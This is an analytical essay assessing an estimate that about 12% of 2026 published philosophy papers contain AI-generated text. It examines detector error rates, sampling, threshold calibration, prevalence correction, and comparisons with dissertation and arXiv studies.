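In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, the writer Freddie deBoer describes testing Pangram after a reader accused him of using AI. He tested an essay of about 5,000 words that he says he wrote entirely himself. Pangram labeled a 300-word section 100% AI-written, with high confidence, but labeled the whole essay, including that section, 100% human. When he split the section into smaller pieces, Pangram labeled those human as well.

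He also added 71 words written by ChatGPT to a 239-word paragraph of his own from 2017, and Pangram classified the entire passage as AI-generated. In dozens of such trials, he never got a mixed result. It took him about fifteen minutes to write a 100-word paragraph that Pangram labeled AI-generated, and he argues that some people must write like that naturally.

These are one person's experiments, mostly on short texts and partly designed to make Pangram fail. Conflicting verdicts on a text and its parts are also not that strange, and MELD could produce them too. A 300-word passage contains only 6% of the tokens in a 5,000-word essay, so it can fill only about a quarter of the top quarter of tokens. The passage could therefore score well above the threshold on its own while the whole essay scores well below it. Still, deBoer's results are a good reason to distrust Pangram's percentages for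 mixed texts, which some of the counts in other fields depend on.

DeBoer also questions the error rates. He cites Pangram's figures as 0.19% overall and about one in 10,000 for academic essays, while Noichl gives one in 10,000 as the overall rate. At 0.19%, checking deBoer's roughly 1,200 posts since ChatGPT's release would produce two or three false accusations. Checking every paragraph separately would raise the number of chances for an error to about 18,000. Counting any paper with a single flagged passage, as a survey might, also creates more chances for an error.

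There are also complaints about missed AI text. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Which AI-writing detector is best?* (2026) gave Pangram two passages of 279 and 506 words that ChatGPT 5.4 had written almost entirely, and Pangram labeled both completely human. Two passages from an anonymous commenter are very weak evidence, but they fit Epoch AI's finding that misses are now a bigger problem than false alarms.

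### Non-native writers

The best-known criticism of detectors is that they are biased against people who write in a second language. It goes back to a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford, who tested seven detectors. Paul Welty's *On the death of the author and the birth of the detector* reports that they flagged 61% of essays by non-native English speakers but only 5% of those by native speakers. Many early detectors measured how predictable a text's words were. People writing in a second language tend to use common words and simple constructions, which makes their text more predictable and therefore more like an LLM's output.

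Pangram and MELD don't use predictability in this way. They learn from examples of both kinds of writing, so the 61% is weak evidence about them. But this doesn't prove they are fair. Neither Jabarian and Imas nor Epoch AI compared native and non-native writers, and Li and colleagues acknowledged in May that they hadn't tested MELD for differences between groups of writers. They recommend setting a separate threshold for each population when the stakes are high.

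Doctoral dissertations provide the best indirect evidence. Daniel Gross and colleagues, whose working paper Weinberg quotes, looked for AI writing in US science and engineering dissertations from 2019 to 2026. Many students in these fields come from abroad, yet AI writing was "absent before 2023". A detector with a bias similar to that of the 2023 tools would have flagged many of the earlier dissertations. In later years, the study found more AI writing among students from non-English-speaking backgrounds. Since the detector found none before ChatGPT, most of that difference probably reflects greater use of LLMs.

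In Noichl's study, a bias against non-native speakers would affect individual authors more than the estimated total. His threshold allows 1% of all the older papers to be flagged. If non-native speakers wrote a quarter of those papers but accounted for half of the false alarms, 2% of their papers would be flagged, compared with about 0.7% of everyone else's. The overall rate would still be 1% unless the share of non-native authors changed after 2022. An editor who used the same threshold on submissions would wrongly suspect non-native authors three times as often as others.

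### LLMs that recognize authors

General-purpose LLMs may soon compete with specialized detectors. Weinberg (2026), in *What the End of Anonymous Writing Means for Academia*, reported on a November 2026 preprint, *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. The preprint tested leading LLMs by giving them a single text and a simple question about who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. They could often tell whether a person or an AI had written the text, which company's AI it was, and in many cases which person.

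In the results that Weinberg quotes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best. It correctly identified who had written 56% of a set of private peer reviews, and for recent Reddit comments it gave the right username in 31% of cases. The peer-review result is of limited generality because the reviews came from only six writers, but a larger study of thousands of reviews is under way. People who have published a lot are the easiest to identify. Having an AI paraphrase the text reduces the risk of identification but doesn't remove it.

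An LLM that can recognize a philosopher's usual style might detect that a new paper doesn't match it, which neither MELD nor Pangram can do. But an editor or referee who asks such an LLM whether an anonymous submission is AI-written might also learn the author's name. One commenter on Weinberg's post replied that anonymous review in philosophy already depends on an honor system, since referees can often find out who wrote a paper if they want to.

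## Collecting the papers and setting the threshold

Noichl needed thousands of full texts to run the detector on, and he took them from four sources that anyone can read for free. Two are journals, *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo*, which he considers well respected. The other two are archives, PhilSci-Archive and PhilArchive. A program collected the papers from the websites of the journals and PhilSci-Archive. He got the PhilArchive papers through CORE, a service that gathers open-access papers from many archives.

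| Source | Papers after filtering | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| *Philosophers' Imprint* | 196 | 0.6% |
| *Ergo* | 372 | 1.1% |
| PhilSci-Archive | 4,723 | 13.4% |
| PhilArchive, through CORE | 29,954 | 85.0% |

### What the filters keep out

Noichl kept only papers from 2021 onward with at least 1,500 words. Starting in 2021 gave him two years of papers from before ChatGPT, which he needed to set the threshold. It also avoided testing MELD on papers it was trained on. MELD's training examples of human prose include arXiv papers written before 2021, and some philosophers of physics post their work on arXiv. MELD might give such papers unusually low scores because it was trained to classify them as human. Li and colleagues removed all 1.7 million papers with any link to MELD's training data before using MELD to study arXiv.

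The 1,500-word minimum removes abstracts, corrections and files from which a program could extract only a page or two. It also excludes many book reviews and short replies, so the estimate is mainly about articles. MELD makes more mistakes on very short texts. With its default threshold, it flagged 1.6% of the human texts in Li and colleagues' validation set, but 5.5% of those with at most 192 words. A text of 1,500 words is far longer than that and roughly fills one of MELD's windows.

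For PhilArchive, Noichl added two filters, keeping only English articles of at most 30,000 words. PhilPapers' *Content Policy and Code of Conduct*, at least in its 2020 wording, allows books and dissertations as well as articles. A 90,000-word dissertation fills about 60 windows, so if each window were scored separately, it would have far more chances of a false alarm than an article. The language filter is necessary because Li and colleagues tested MELD only on English, so we don't know what a high score for a French paper would mean.

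Noichl could have applied the same two filters to PhilSci-Archive. According to its *Archive Policy*, the archive accepts monographs and requires ordinary submissions to be in English, but its "Echoes" section of peer-reviewed articles includes some in other languages. These texts are probably too few to change the result, but anyone repeating the study could easily exclude them.

None of the filters checks whether a paper is philosophy. PhilPapers also accepts interdisciplinary work and other writing that might interest philosophers, which may explain the machine-learning articles Noichl came across in his earlier project. Such articles could push the estimate up, because computer scientists' prose has changed more than that of many other researchers. When Li and colleagues compared arXiv papers from 2026 with older ones in the same field, a new section on computer vision scored higher than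 an old one 83% of the time (50% would mean no change). In theoretical high-energy physics, the figure was 66%.

### The incomplete year

The data are least complete for 2026, the most important year. Noichl notes that CORE had only about a third of that year's PhilArchive records. This is still a large sample, and it would give a fair estimate if the missing papers were similar to the rest. But if CORE collects papers roughly in the order authors deposit them, most of its 2026 papers come from the first months of the year. The estimate would then be too low for the whole year if AI use kept growing. Comparing the deposit dates in CORE and on PhilArchive would show whether the sample is skewed toward the early months.

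Collections like CORE depend on descriptions supplied by archives, and these can contain errors. OpenAlex, a similar service, gathers records from about 5,000 sources. *Data update (repository source attribution fix)* (Priem, 2026) reports that OpenAlex corrected the records of 44 million works in February 2026, many of which had the wrong source or none. A wrong year would harm a study like Noichl's more than a wrong source, because a 2025 paper dated 2022 would be placed among the papers assumed to be free of AI text.

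### Where the published papers come from

The headline figure of 12% covers 11,954 published papers. *Philosophers' Imprint* and *Ergo* supply only 568 papers, so at least 11,386 of the published papers, or 95%, must be copies from the archives. These are about a third of all the archive papers in the sample. The 12% therefore mostly describes published papers whose authors put a copy online, and the two journals hardly affect it.

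PhilPapers makes it fairly easy to separate published papers from drafts, because its records have a line for publication details. In *philpapers 260508*, a copy of these records from May 2026, the line for Donna Haraway's "Situated Knowledges" lists the journal *Feminist Studies* with volume and page numbers, while the line for a chapter by Ned Block lists the book's editor and publisher. Someone repeating the study could count a paper as published if this line includes a journal. They would also have to decide how to treat accepted papers that don't have page numbers yet, which matters most for 2026.

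PhilSci-Archive is harder to sort. According to its instructions, authors label their own deposits as a "preprint", "conference paper" or "other", and none of these labels shows whether a journal later accepted the paper. Authors can add a separate record that links to the published article, but some probably never do. The same paper may also be in both archives, or in *Ergo* and PhilArchive, and it counts twice unless someone removes the duplicate. Because each source has its own threshold, MELD could flag one copy but not the other.

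"Published" can also include both leading journals and ones that few philosophers have heard of, so the rate for top journals may differ from 12%. A breakdown by journal would be more useful to an editor than the overall figure.

### Who deposits papers

Scholars upload their own work to PhilPapers, as the University of Illinois Library points out, so the sample includes only those who chose to. The dissertation study that Weinberg reported had a much better basis. The researchers processed the abstracts of nearly all US science and engineering dissertations and checked them against complete dissertations drawn at random within each field and year. Nothing similar exists for philosophy articles, most of which are behind paywalls.

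The open archives hold only a small part of philosophy. PhilPapers lists about 2.8 million works of all periods, according to Clarkson University's *PhilPapers*, while PhilArchive holds about 75,000, according to the directory SPI-Hub. Journals that let authors share their papers are probably overrepresented, and so is the philosophy of science, which has its own archive. Books and works in languages other than English are almost absent. Well-known philosophers whose readers have library access may see less reason to deposit a paper.

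It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the estimate. Authors without the support of a wealthy university may rely more on free archives, and if more of them write in a second language, they may also use LLMs more often to polish their English. The sample would then overstate AI use in philosophy as a whole. But authors who used an LLM heavily might avoid posting an extra copy that anyone can test, which would make the sample understate it. One could partly check this by obtaining every article in a few journals through a library and comparing the flagged share of articles with and without an archive copy.

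### Whether the copy matches the printed article

An archive copy may differ from what the journal printed, because PhilSci-Archive accepts working drafts and submitted versions as well as final versions after peer review. For example, an author may deposit a draft written without an LLM and then use one to answer the referees' objections. The printed article would then contain AI text that the archive copy lacks.

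On arXiv, revisions make almost no difference to the total. Li and colleagues found that MELD flagged 25.4% of the sections in papers from January to July 2026, and 25.1% when they used only the first version of each paper. Philosophers may revise more heavily than physicists or computer scientists, since their referees often ask for new arguments, but the effect would have to be many times larger to matter much for a figure of 12%.

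Later versions are a bigger problem for the old papers. Authors can replace a file on PhilSci-Archive, so a paper from 2022 may contain sentences that an LLM polished in 2024. Suppose a source has 1,500 papers from 2021 and 2022, and MELD flags 15 of them at the chosen threshold, all counted as false alarms. If 8 of those 15 contain later AI edits, only 7 are false alarms, or about 0.5% of the papers. The threshold is then stricter than intended, and the estimate is too low. Using only files uploaded before December 2022 would solve this.

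### Placing the threshold

Calibration means setting the threshold on texts that are known to be human. For each source, the procedure has four steps:

1. Run MELD on every paper from 2021 and 2022.
2. Sort these papers by score, from highest to lowest.
3. Put the threshold just below the top 1%. With 1,500 papers, 15 score above it.
4. Flag every later paper that scores above the same threshold.

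The procedure requires no AI text. It sets the false positive rate but does not measure how much AI text MELD detects, which depends on the detector and on how philosophers use LLMs.

Almost all of 2021 and 2022 predates ChatGPT. Journal articles from those years are especially unlikely to contain its text, since authors usually finish articles many months before publication. An archived draft could date from December 2022, but that is one month out of 24. The arXiv results also support the cutoff, since the share of sections that Li and colleagues flagged stayed between 0.8% and 1.5% every year from 2016 to 2022, then rose to 4.1% in 2023.

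The threshold is set so that MELD flags about 1% of the papers from 2021 and 2022 however good or bad a detector it is, so the low share in those years is not evidence that it works. A fairer test is to leave out one of the old years when setting the threshold and then apply the threshold to that year. Li and colleagues did this for each year from 2016 to 2022 and found false positive rates between 0.86% and 1.64%. Noichl's data would allow a smaller version of this test, with the threshold set on papers from 2021 and applied to papers from 2022.

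### Why each source has its own threshold

The threshold that comes with MELD is meant to flag 1% of human texts, but in Li and colleagues' tests it flagged between 0% and 1.9%, depending on the type of writing. Li and colleagues warn on the page for the May version that very formal prose may need its own calibration texts.

Noichl set a separate threshold for each of the four sources. PhilArchive supplies 85% of the papers, so it would have determined a combined threshold almost alone, and the rate could have been 1% overall but 3% for *Ergo* without anyone noticing.

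They don't prevent the same problem within a source. About two-thirds of the archive papers are not in the published group. Suppose a threshold set on all of a source's old papers flags 1.3% of the unpublished ones and 0.4% of the published ones. The average is 1%, as intended, but the headline figure depends on the rate for published papers, which is 0.4%. The published papers could just as easily have the higher rate. To find out, one only has to count the published papers from 2021 and 2022 that MELD flags.

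### One percent of 65 papers

Separate thresholds have a drawback, because the journals have few old papers. If the 196 papers from *Philosophers' Imprint* are spread evenly over the six years, about 65 of them are from 2021 and 2022. One percent of 65 is less than one paper, so the threshold has to be at or above the highest score among those papers.

That highest score depends heavily on chance. If the true false positive rate is p, the probability that none of 65 human papers scores above the threshold is (1 − p)^65. This falls to 5% when p is about 4.5%, so we can only say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.5%. The table gives this upper limit for each of the four sources, assuming an even spread and a threshold that flags as many old papers as possible, up to 1%.

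| Source | Papers from 2021–22 | Old papers flagged | False positive rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophers' Imprint* | 65 | 0 | 4.5% |
| *Ergo* | 124 | 1 | 3.8% |
| PhilSci-Archive | 1,574 | 15 | 1.5% |
| PhilArchive | 9,985 | 99 | 1.2% |

Software can make this slightly worse, because many programs place the threshold for the top 1% of 65 scores between the highest and the second highest. One old paper is then above the threshold, and the limit for *Philosophers' Imprint* rises to about 7%.

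A higher false positive rate for *Philosophers' Imprint* would barely change the overall estimate. If the rate were 4.5% instead of 1%, MELD would wrongly flag about seven more of the journal's 196 papers, which is 0.06% of the published group. The rate matters much more for claims about the journal itself. If MELD flagged 3 of 33 papers from one year, the chance of three or more false alarms would be about 0.4% at a false positive rate of 1%, so at least one of the papers would almost certainly contain AI text. At 4.5%, the chance would be 18%, and all three could easily be human-written. Noichl's remark that AI text fairly often gets into "decent journals" would need support from more than a handful of papers in these two journals.

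More old papers would lower the limit. Treating the two journals as one source gives 189 papers and a limit of about 2.5%. Reaching 2% would take around 600 papers. Collecting that many from *Philosophers' Imprint* alone would mean going back about 18 years, when philosophers may have written differently.

### Papers or passages

The 1% could refer to papers or to windows. If it means that 1% of human-written windows score above the threshold, and one such window is enough to flag a paper, then the share of human papers flagged could be much higher. For 8,000-word papers, which have five windows each, it could be up to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. It would be lower if the false alarms cluster in the same papers, as they probably do when an author's style resembles an LLM's.

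The main figure has one column per paper, which suggests that Noichl gave each paper one score. The 1% would then be a share of papers, despite the phrase "share of text" in the figure's description. Li and colleagues count sections, so their arXiv percentages are not directly comparable with a share of papers.

### When human writing changes

The calibration holds only if people in 2026 write much as they did in 2021 and 2022. If human prose has moved closer to that of LLMs, the false positive rate is now above 1%, and the new rate can't be measured with old papers. If scores for human text follow a bell curve, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises the rate from 1% to 3.4%.

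Some of this drift predates ChatGPT. In Li and colleagues' arXiv data, the median section of 2016 scored higher than 47.7% of the sections from 2016 to 2022, and the median section of 2022 scored higher than 54.3%. The flagged share didn't rise over those years, so the change affected typical papers more than the extreme scores that cause false alarms. By 2026, the median had reached 89.5%. The median rose about 7 points in the six years before ChatGPT and 35 in less than four years after it, which is too fast for the earlier trend to explain.

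The arrival of new authors can't explain the rise either. Li and colleagues followed 23,404 first authors who published both before 2023 and afterward, and 77% of them scored higher in the later period. Many of these people presumably use LLMs, but some may have picked up the phrasing from reading AI text, and a detector can't distinguish between these causes.

Writers also react against LLM vocabulary. The word "delve" became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then declined once people recognized it as a sign of AI, according to *New Study* (2025), a news report on AI text in research papers. In the report, data scientist Dmitry Kobak suggests that authors may be removing such words to avoid detection. This affects studies that count particular words more than it affects MELD, which doesn't look for them.

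Changes in topic could cause false alarms that papers from 2021 would not reveal. Philosophers now write about LLMs and sometimes quote them at length. An 8,000-word paper that quotes 1,200 words of ChatGPT's answers contains as much AI text as the earlier example with one generated section, and MELD would probably flag it even if the author wrote the rest. Removing block quotations before scoring would prevent most of these cases.

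A new format can also shift detector scores. The machine-learning conference ICLR changed its review form between 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and Li and colleagues found that the detector scores of its reviews rose or fell depending on the version of the detector. A journal that redesigned its pages or changed its abstract format after 2022 might cause a similar shift. The best protection would be a set of recent papers whose authors can document that they wrote without AI, for instance with a full history of their drafts. A few hundred such papers would be enough to measure directly how often MELD flags human philosophy today.

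## The 12 percent figure and its uncertainty

MELD flags about 12% of the published philosophy papers from 2026 in Noichl's sample. The share rises after 2022 from about 1%, the rate he chose when he set the thresholds.

Most of the 11,954 published papers are from earlier years, so the 12% rests on only a fraction of them. CORE had only about a third of PhilArchive's 2026 records. If the published papers are otherwise spread evenly over the six years, about 750 are from 2026, and MELD flagged about 90 of those. If people had written all 750 without AI, a 1% false positive rate would have produced seven or eight flags. Chance can't explain a gap that large, but with 750 papers the 95% margin of error is still about 2.3 points either way. The same method applied to every comparable paper from 2026 could plausibly give 10% or 14%.

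Noichl's other finding, that AI text increasingly clogs the preprint archives, concerns a different group of papers. PhilSci-Archive lends it some support, reporting "a sharp increase in junk submissions" since LLMs became easily accessible. Junk isn't the same as AI text, though, and a moderator may reject a paper for its content alone. Since 15 June 2026, the archive has accepted submissions only from people in certain categories, which makes 2026 harder to compare with earlier years. If the flagged share of drafts fell in the second half of the year, that might only mean the archive had turned away the people who submitted the most AI text. The 12% figure is much less affected because it covers only published papers.

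### Correcting for false alarms and misses

The 12% figure is the uncorrected share of papers that MELD flagged. It includes some human-written papers and leaves out the AI-assisted papers that MELD missed. If both error rates are known, a short calculation corrects for them.

Let p be the prevalence, t the true positive rate and f the false positive rate. Papers with AI text make up a share p of the total, and MELD flags a fraction t of them. The human-written papers make up the remaining 1 − p, and MELD flags a fraction f of those. Adding the two groups gives the share flagged:

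share flagged = t × p + f × (1 − p) = f + (t − f) × p

Solving for p gives the correction:

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (t − f)

The numerator subtracts the flags that would appear even if nobody used AI, and the denominator scales up the rest to account for missed papers. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

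With the rates Noichl quotes, 1% false positives and 99.7% true positives, the result is (0.12 − 0.01) / (0.997 − 0.01), or 11.1%. Other assumptions lead to other results:

| Assumption | False positive rate | True positive rate | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates Noichl quotes | 1% | 99.7% | 11.1% |
| More false alarms | 3% | 99.7% | 9.3% |
| More missed AI text | 1% | 75% | 14.9% |
| Both | 3% | 75% | 12.5% |

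In the last case the two kinds of error nearly cancel out, so the corrected figure is almost the same as the raw one. The 12% figure could therefore be about right even if MELD is much less accurate on philosophy papers than in its developers' tests.

The correction treats the 12% as a share of papers. If it were a share of passages, the same formula would give the prevalence of AI-generated passages, provided the error rates were also measured on passages. Estimating the share of affected papers would then require an assumption about how many AI-generated passages such a paper contains.

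Noichl warns that the figure depends on the threshold, but the threshold affects the raw share much more than the corrected one. Suppose 11.1% of papers contain AI text. At a threshold that flags 1% of human papers, MELD flags 12% of all papers. A looser threshold that flags 5% of human papers and nearly all AI papers would raise this to 15.5%, and a very strict one that flags 0.01% of human papers and 90% of AI papers would lower it to 10%. The correction formula turns all three figures back into 11.1%, provided the error rates are right. Li and colleagues tried thresholds of 1%, 5% and 10% on arXiv and found the same pattern over the years with each.

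A change of detector is harder to correct for. If one detector classifies a lightly polished paper as AI text and another does not, they are measuring different things, and no formula can make their results agree.

### Which assumptions matter most

The estimate is far more sensitive to the false positive rate than to the true positive rate. Raising the false positive rate by one percentage point lowers the estimate by about 0.9 points, while the true positive rate has to fall by about eight points to raise the estimate by one. But Noichl's old papers also provide a fairly precise measure of the false positive rate. The small calibration samples hardly affect the total, since most of it comes from PhilArchive. If PhilArchive's actual false positive rate were 1.2%, the upper limit from the previous section, and the same rate applied to every source, the estimate would be 11.0% instead of 11.1%.

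The more serious concern about the false positive rate is that people may have changed how they write since 2022. If scores again follow a bell curve, human prose would have to have shifted by about 1.15 standard deviations to explain the whole 12%, whereas the rise in the median arXiv score between 2016 and 2022 corresponds to a shift of about 0.17. Such a change could therefore plausibly lower the estimate by a percentage point or two, but it is very unlikely to account for most of it.

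There is much less evidence for the true positive rate. If it were 75%, the prevalence would be 14.9%, and if it were 50%, the prevalence would be 22.4%. The 99.7% that Noichl quotes comes from short texts written entirely by LLMs, but published papers often mix human and AI writing. With the token scores from the earlier example of a paper with one AI-written section, and a threshold of zero, MELD flags the paper only once AI tokens make up four-ninths of the top-scoring quarter. That is 11% of the paper, or about 900 words out of 8,000.

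Many philosophers may use less than that. In Li and colleagues' arXiv data, scores have risen most for conclusions, by 3.4 standard deviations of the older scores, compared with less than one for methods, results and abstracts. If philosophers use LLMs in the same way, some will have one write only a 400-word conclusion. Under the same assumptions, such a paper would score about −2.2, and MELD would miss it.

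Anyone with access to the old papers could measure MELD's detection rate directly. They could take 300 philosophy papers from 2021, have current LLMs polish some, write new conclusions for others and completely rewrite the rest, then run MELD on the results with Noichl's thresholds. If MELD caught 75% of them, the margin of error would be about five percentage points. This test would take little work and would probably be the most useful addition to the study. The overall detection rate would still be uncertain because it depends on how common each use is among philosophers, which only they know.

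The definition of AI text affects both rates. If it covers only papers that an LLM generated from beginning to end, every polished or translated paper that MELD flags is a false positive, and the false positive rate is no longer 1%. The new rate can't be estimated from old papers, because nobody was polishing papers with ChatGPT in 2021. The correction can therefore estimate the prevalence of AI assistance that shows in the wording, but not of AI authorship.

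### What a flag means for one paper

A sound estimate for a whole field can still be weak evidence against a particular author. If 11.1% of 1,000 papers contained AI text, 111 would contain it and 889 would not. At the rates Noichl quotes, MELD would flag nearly all of the 111 and about 9 of the 889, so about one in thirteen of the roughly 120 flagged papers would be human-written.

The proportion depends heavily on how common AI text is. Among 1,000 papers from a journal where the prevalence is only 2%, MELD flags 20 papers with AI text and 10 without:

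| False positive rate | True positive rate | Prevalence | AI papers flagged | Human papers flagged | Flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.7% | 11.1% | 111 | 9 | 7% |
| 1% | 99.7% | 2% | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| 3% | 75% | 12.5% | 94 | 26 | 22% |

The first and third rows both produce about 120 flags, so they would look identical in a survey. The difference between them is small for the field as a whole (11.1% against 12.5%) but large for authors, because nearly three times as many are wrongly flagged in one row as in the other.

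These percentages are averages over all the flagged papers. A paper far above the threshold is more likely to contain AI text than one just above it. An editor may also have other evidence for AI text, such as invented references, or against it, such as a full set of the author's drafts.

The probability that a paper with a given detector score is AI-written depends on how common AI text is in the collection it comes from. The *Dialectica* editors who wrote to Daily Nous in 2024 wondered whether a journal could refuse an article solely because a website put the likelihood of AI generation above some limit, "say, 90%". Suppose a detector's makers worked out its scores for a collection that is half human and half AI, and that a score of 90% is exactly right there. That score is then nine times as common among AI texts as among human ones. In a collection with 11.1% AI text, the same score means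 a probability of only 53%, and at 2% it means 16%. Li and colleagues found that even in a balanced collection, MELD's converted score was off by 6.5 percentage points on average.

Noichl isn't judging individuals, so he can accept a false positive rate of 1%, far higher than the one in 10,000 that Pangram reports. A stricter threshold would wrongly flag fewer papers but would miss more of the lightly edited ones he wants to count. At a 1% rate, MELD probably flagged more than 100 human-written papers among the 11,954 published, compared with about one at Pangram's rate. These errors do little harm in a survey that names nobody, since the correction subtracts them, but a list of flagged papers with their authors' names could harm people who were wrongly flagged.

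People can be falsely accused of using AI even without a survey. In August 2026, an anonymous person accused a junior scholar of using generative AI to write an article in the open-access journal *Political Philosophy*. The accusation was false, according to Leiter Reports' *Anonymous person falsely accuses junior scholar of using generative AI* (2026), which approved of the journal's response and urged people to be much more cautious. Junior philosophers have the most to lose, because hiring committees may hear the accusation but not the correction.

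In *Is AI Taking My Job Already?* (2026), the political scientist Paul Musgrave ran a handful of articles from his own field through Pangram. He withheld the names of the journals and authors because he considered the results "indicative" and not "probative". Most of the articles with high scores seemed to be by people who were not native English speakers, and Musgrave thought it entirely plausible that they had used machine translation. Even a correct flag therefore does not establish that the author did anything wrong.

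### Objections to the estimate

Many academics distrust any figure that comes from a detector. In the comments on Daily Nous' 2024 post, Rob Hughes asked whether there was any published, independently funded research on how well detectors work. Such research now exists, and the tests by Jabarian and Imas and by Epoch AI are favorable on the whole, but they cover commercial products and not MELD. The old papers Noichl tested provide a separate check on MELD's false positive rate, but its true positive rate comes entirely from Li and colleagues' own tests, so the objection still applies there.

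Some people did write like LLMs before LLMs existed, which is another common complaint. Their papers are presumably among the 1% of old papers that MELD flags, and the correction subtracts them as long as they are no more common now than in 2021. The complaint is much stronger when an editor is dealing with one of these people, because MELD will repeatedly flag their natural prose.

A subtler version is that philosophers have read so much LLM text that more of them now write that way unaided. Li and colleagues followed arXiv authors across 2023 and found that 36% stayed within the normal variation of earlier years, 42% changed modestly, and 22% changed substantially or more. If reading were the main cause, we would expect most people to change by a similar, small amount. The wide spread looks more like the effect of a tool that only some people have taken up. This evidence isn't conclusive,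 because the changes run continuously from small to large, with no gap separating those who use LLMs from those who have merely picked up their phrasing.

Critics can also object that the figure combines harmless uses of AI with serious ones. Noichl did this on purpose, but MELD could help to separate them. Besides its main score, it sorts AI text into six kinds: generated, polished, paraphrased, summarized, expanded, and "humanized", meaning rewritten in a more natural voice. In Li and colleagues' validation tests, its labels were correct 95.6% of the time. MELD produces these labels in the same pass as the score, so breaking down the flagged philosophy papers by kind would take almost no extra computation.

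Such a breakdown would need careful reading, because an LLM had followed a single instruction for each text in the tests, whereas a philosopher may have an LLM translate a draft, then expand one section and polish the whole paper. Translation is also not one of the six kinds. MELD learned to label the imitation translations in its training data as paraphrases, so it might well do the same with a paper that an LLM translated from German. The breakdown would probably still be good enough to show whether most flagged papers look edited or generated, which is what readers of Noichl's title most want to know.

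The 12% figure also does not measure how much AI text the flagged papers contain, and MELD's document score is a poor guide to the amount. But MELD can divide a paper into human and AI stretches, and adding up the AI stretches would give a rough word count. Li and colleagues did not train it on texts with these stretches marked, so someone would first have to test the divisions on papers whose writing history is known.

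The last objection is that detectors will eventually fail to keep up with new LLMs. Noichl himself mentions that this could happen, at least temporarily. It may already have happened with arXiv papers on artificial intelligence, where the share of sections that MELD flagged fell from 47% in January 2026 to 30% in June. It seems unlikely that AI researchers suddenly began using AI less. Li and colleagues noticed that MELD's energy score, a separate measurement that drops when a text is far from every human or LLM style that MELD recognizes, changed at the same time. They suggest that newer LLMs may write differently.

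If so, the 12% is more likely to be too low than too high. Publication delays reduce the problem for journal articles, but a lower figure for 2027 would still be weak evidence that philosophers were using AI less. Anyone repeating the study should record the energy scores as well as the flags, and keep the texts so that a newer detector can rescore the same papers.

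## Other measurements of AI text in academic writing

### Philosophy dissertations

The closest comparison with Noichl's figure comes from doctoral dissertations. At Weinberg's request, Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang ran Pangram on the abstracts of US philosophy dissertations, and Daily Nous published the results a month before Noichl's post. Pangram detected AI text in 1.3% of abstracts from 2024, 7.8% from 2025, and 11.1% of those available for 2026.

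The team counted an abstract as containing AI text if Pangram attributed more than 2% of it to AI. Pangram splits a text into windows of a few hundred words, and many abstracts fit in a single window, so this rule is nearly the same as counting every abstract in which Pangram found any AI text.

When the team searched the ProQuest database for "philosophy" in the department or any subject field, they got around 300% too many dissertations, because people in other disciplines use the word too. Searching only the department name brought in departments such as "Psychology & Philosophy", which the team removed, and missed many philosophy dissertations. For example, it found only one from Stanford's philosophy department between 2016 and 2026. If the search missed highly ranked departments more often than others, the percentages may be a little too high, since AI writing in the sciences is more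 common at lower-ranked programs.

The 2026 figure is also based on only about a quarter of the dissertations expected that year. If that means 100 abstracts, 11 contained AI text, and the margin of error is about six percentage points either way.

*How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026), an earlier and much larger study by the same team, covered about 226,000 graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The share of abstracts with AI writing rose from 1.7% in 2023 to 18.8% in 2025 and 29.4% in the first five months of 2026, according to a Chinese news report on the study, Li Huiyu's *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (2026). The share in mathematics and computer science was 36%. Pangram classified 90% of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-written. Fewer than 5% of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of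 AI, so counting disclosures would miss most of it.

Philosophy's rate is a little over a third of the STEM rate, although the team used different versions of Pangram for the two (4.0 and 3.3.2). Philosophy's rate may also be low for the humanities. Ison's *Increase in AI-generated text in higher education dissertations from 2020 to 2025* reports AI use of 12.8% in the humanities and 18.3% in STEM for 2024–2025. The STEM figure is close to Gross and colleagues' for 2025, but the humanities figure is well above theirs for philosophy.

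### What the agreement shows

The 11.1% for philosophy dissertations equals Noichl's figure once his 12% is corrected for false alarms. With such a small sample, the exact match is luck. The agreement still counts against the idea that a quirk of MELD or of the archives' PDFs produced the 12%, because Pangram is a separately built detector and the abstracts came from another database.

The match doesn't show that either figure is right, because the two detectors may miss the same texts. If MELD is as bad at detecting imitations of an author's style as Pangram was in Epoch AI's test, both counts are too low.

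Unlike MELD, Pangram also appears to leave much lightly AI-polished text unflagged. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) describes a test by the organizers of the machine-learning conference's track for position papers, which argue for a view. They had GPT-5.5 proofread and lightly copyedit ten passages of about 100 words from ten human-written papers, and Pangram flagged none of the results. The sample is too small to be conclusive, and version 4.0 may behave differently from the version they used.

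The figures match even less well after accounting for publication delays. Students usually file a dissertation soon after finishing it, but much of the text in 2026's journal articles was written one or two years earlier. Pangram found AI text in 7.8% of dissertation abstracts from one year earlier and 1.3% from two years earlier. If journal authors used LLMs as much as doctoral students did, and MELD and Pangram counted the same things, we would expect a figure below 8% for papers published in 2026. The higher figure may reflect MELD's broader definition. It could also come from authors outside the US who have an LLM polish their English, or from length, since a full paper has more places for AI text than an abstract.

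Gross and colleagues found that STEM graduates whose dissertations contained AI writing were less likely to go into academic research. If the same is true in philosophy, the people who go on to publish used LLMs less as students, which would make the gap slightly more puzzling.

Running both detectors on the same papers would be a much better test. Someone could take 300 papers that MELD flagged and 300 that it didn't, run all 600 through Pangram, and read the ones where the detectors disagree. At the $5 per paper that Noichl quotes, this would cost $3,000. The economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham spent about that much running Pangram on economics papers, and the company behind Pangram covered it with a grant.

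### The same detector on arXiv

Li and colleagues applied MELD to 5.7 million sections from 1.3 million arXiv papers. They calibrated it as Noichl did, so their results allow the most direct comparison between philosophy and other fields. The flagged share rose from 4.1% in 2023 to 10.5% in 2024, 23.0% in 2025, and 25.4% in January–July 2026.

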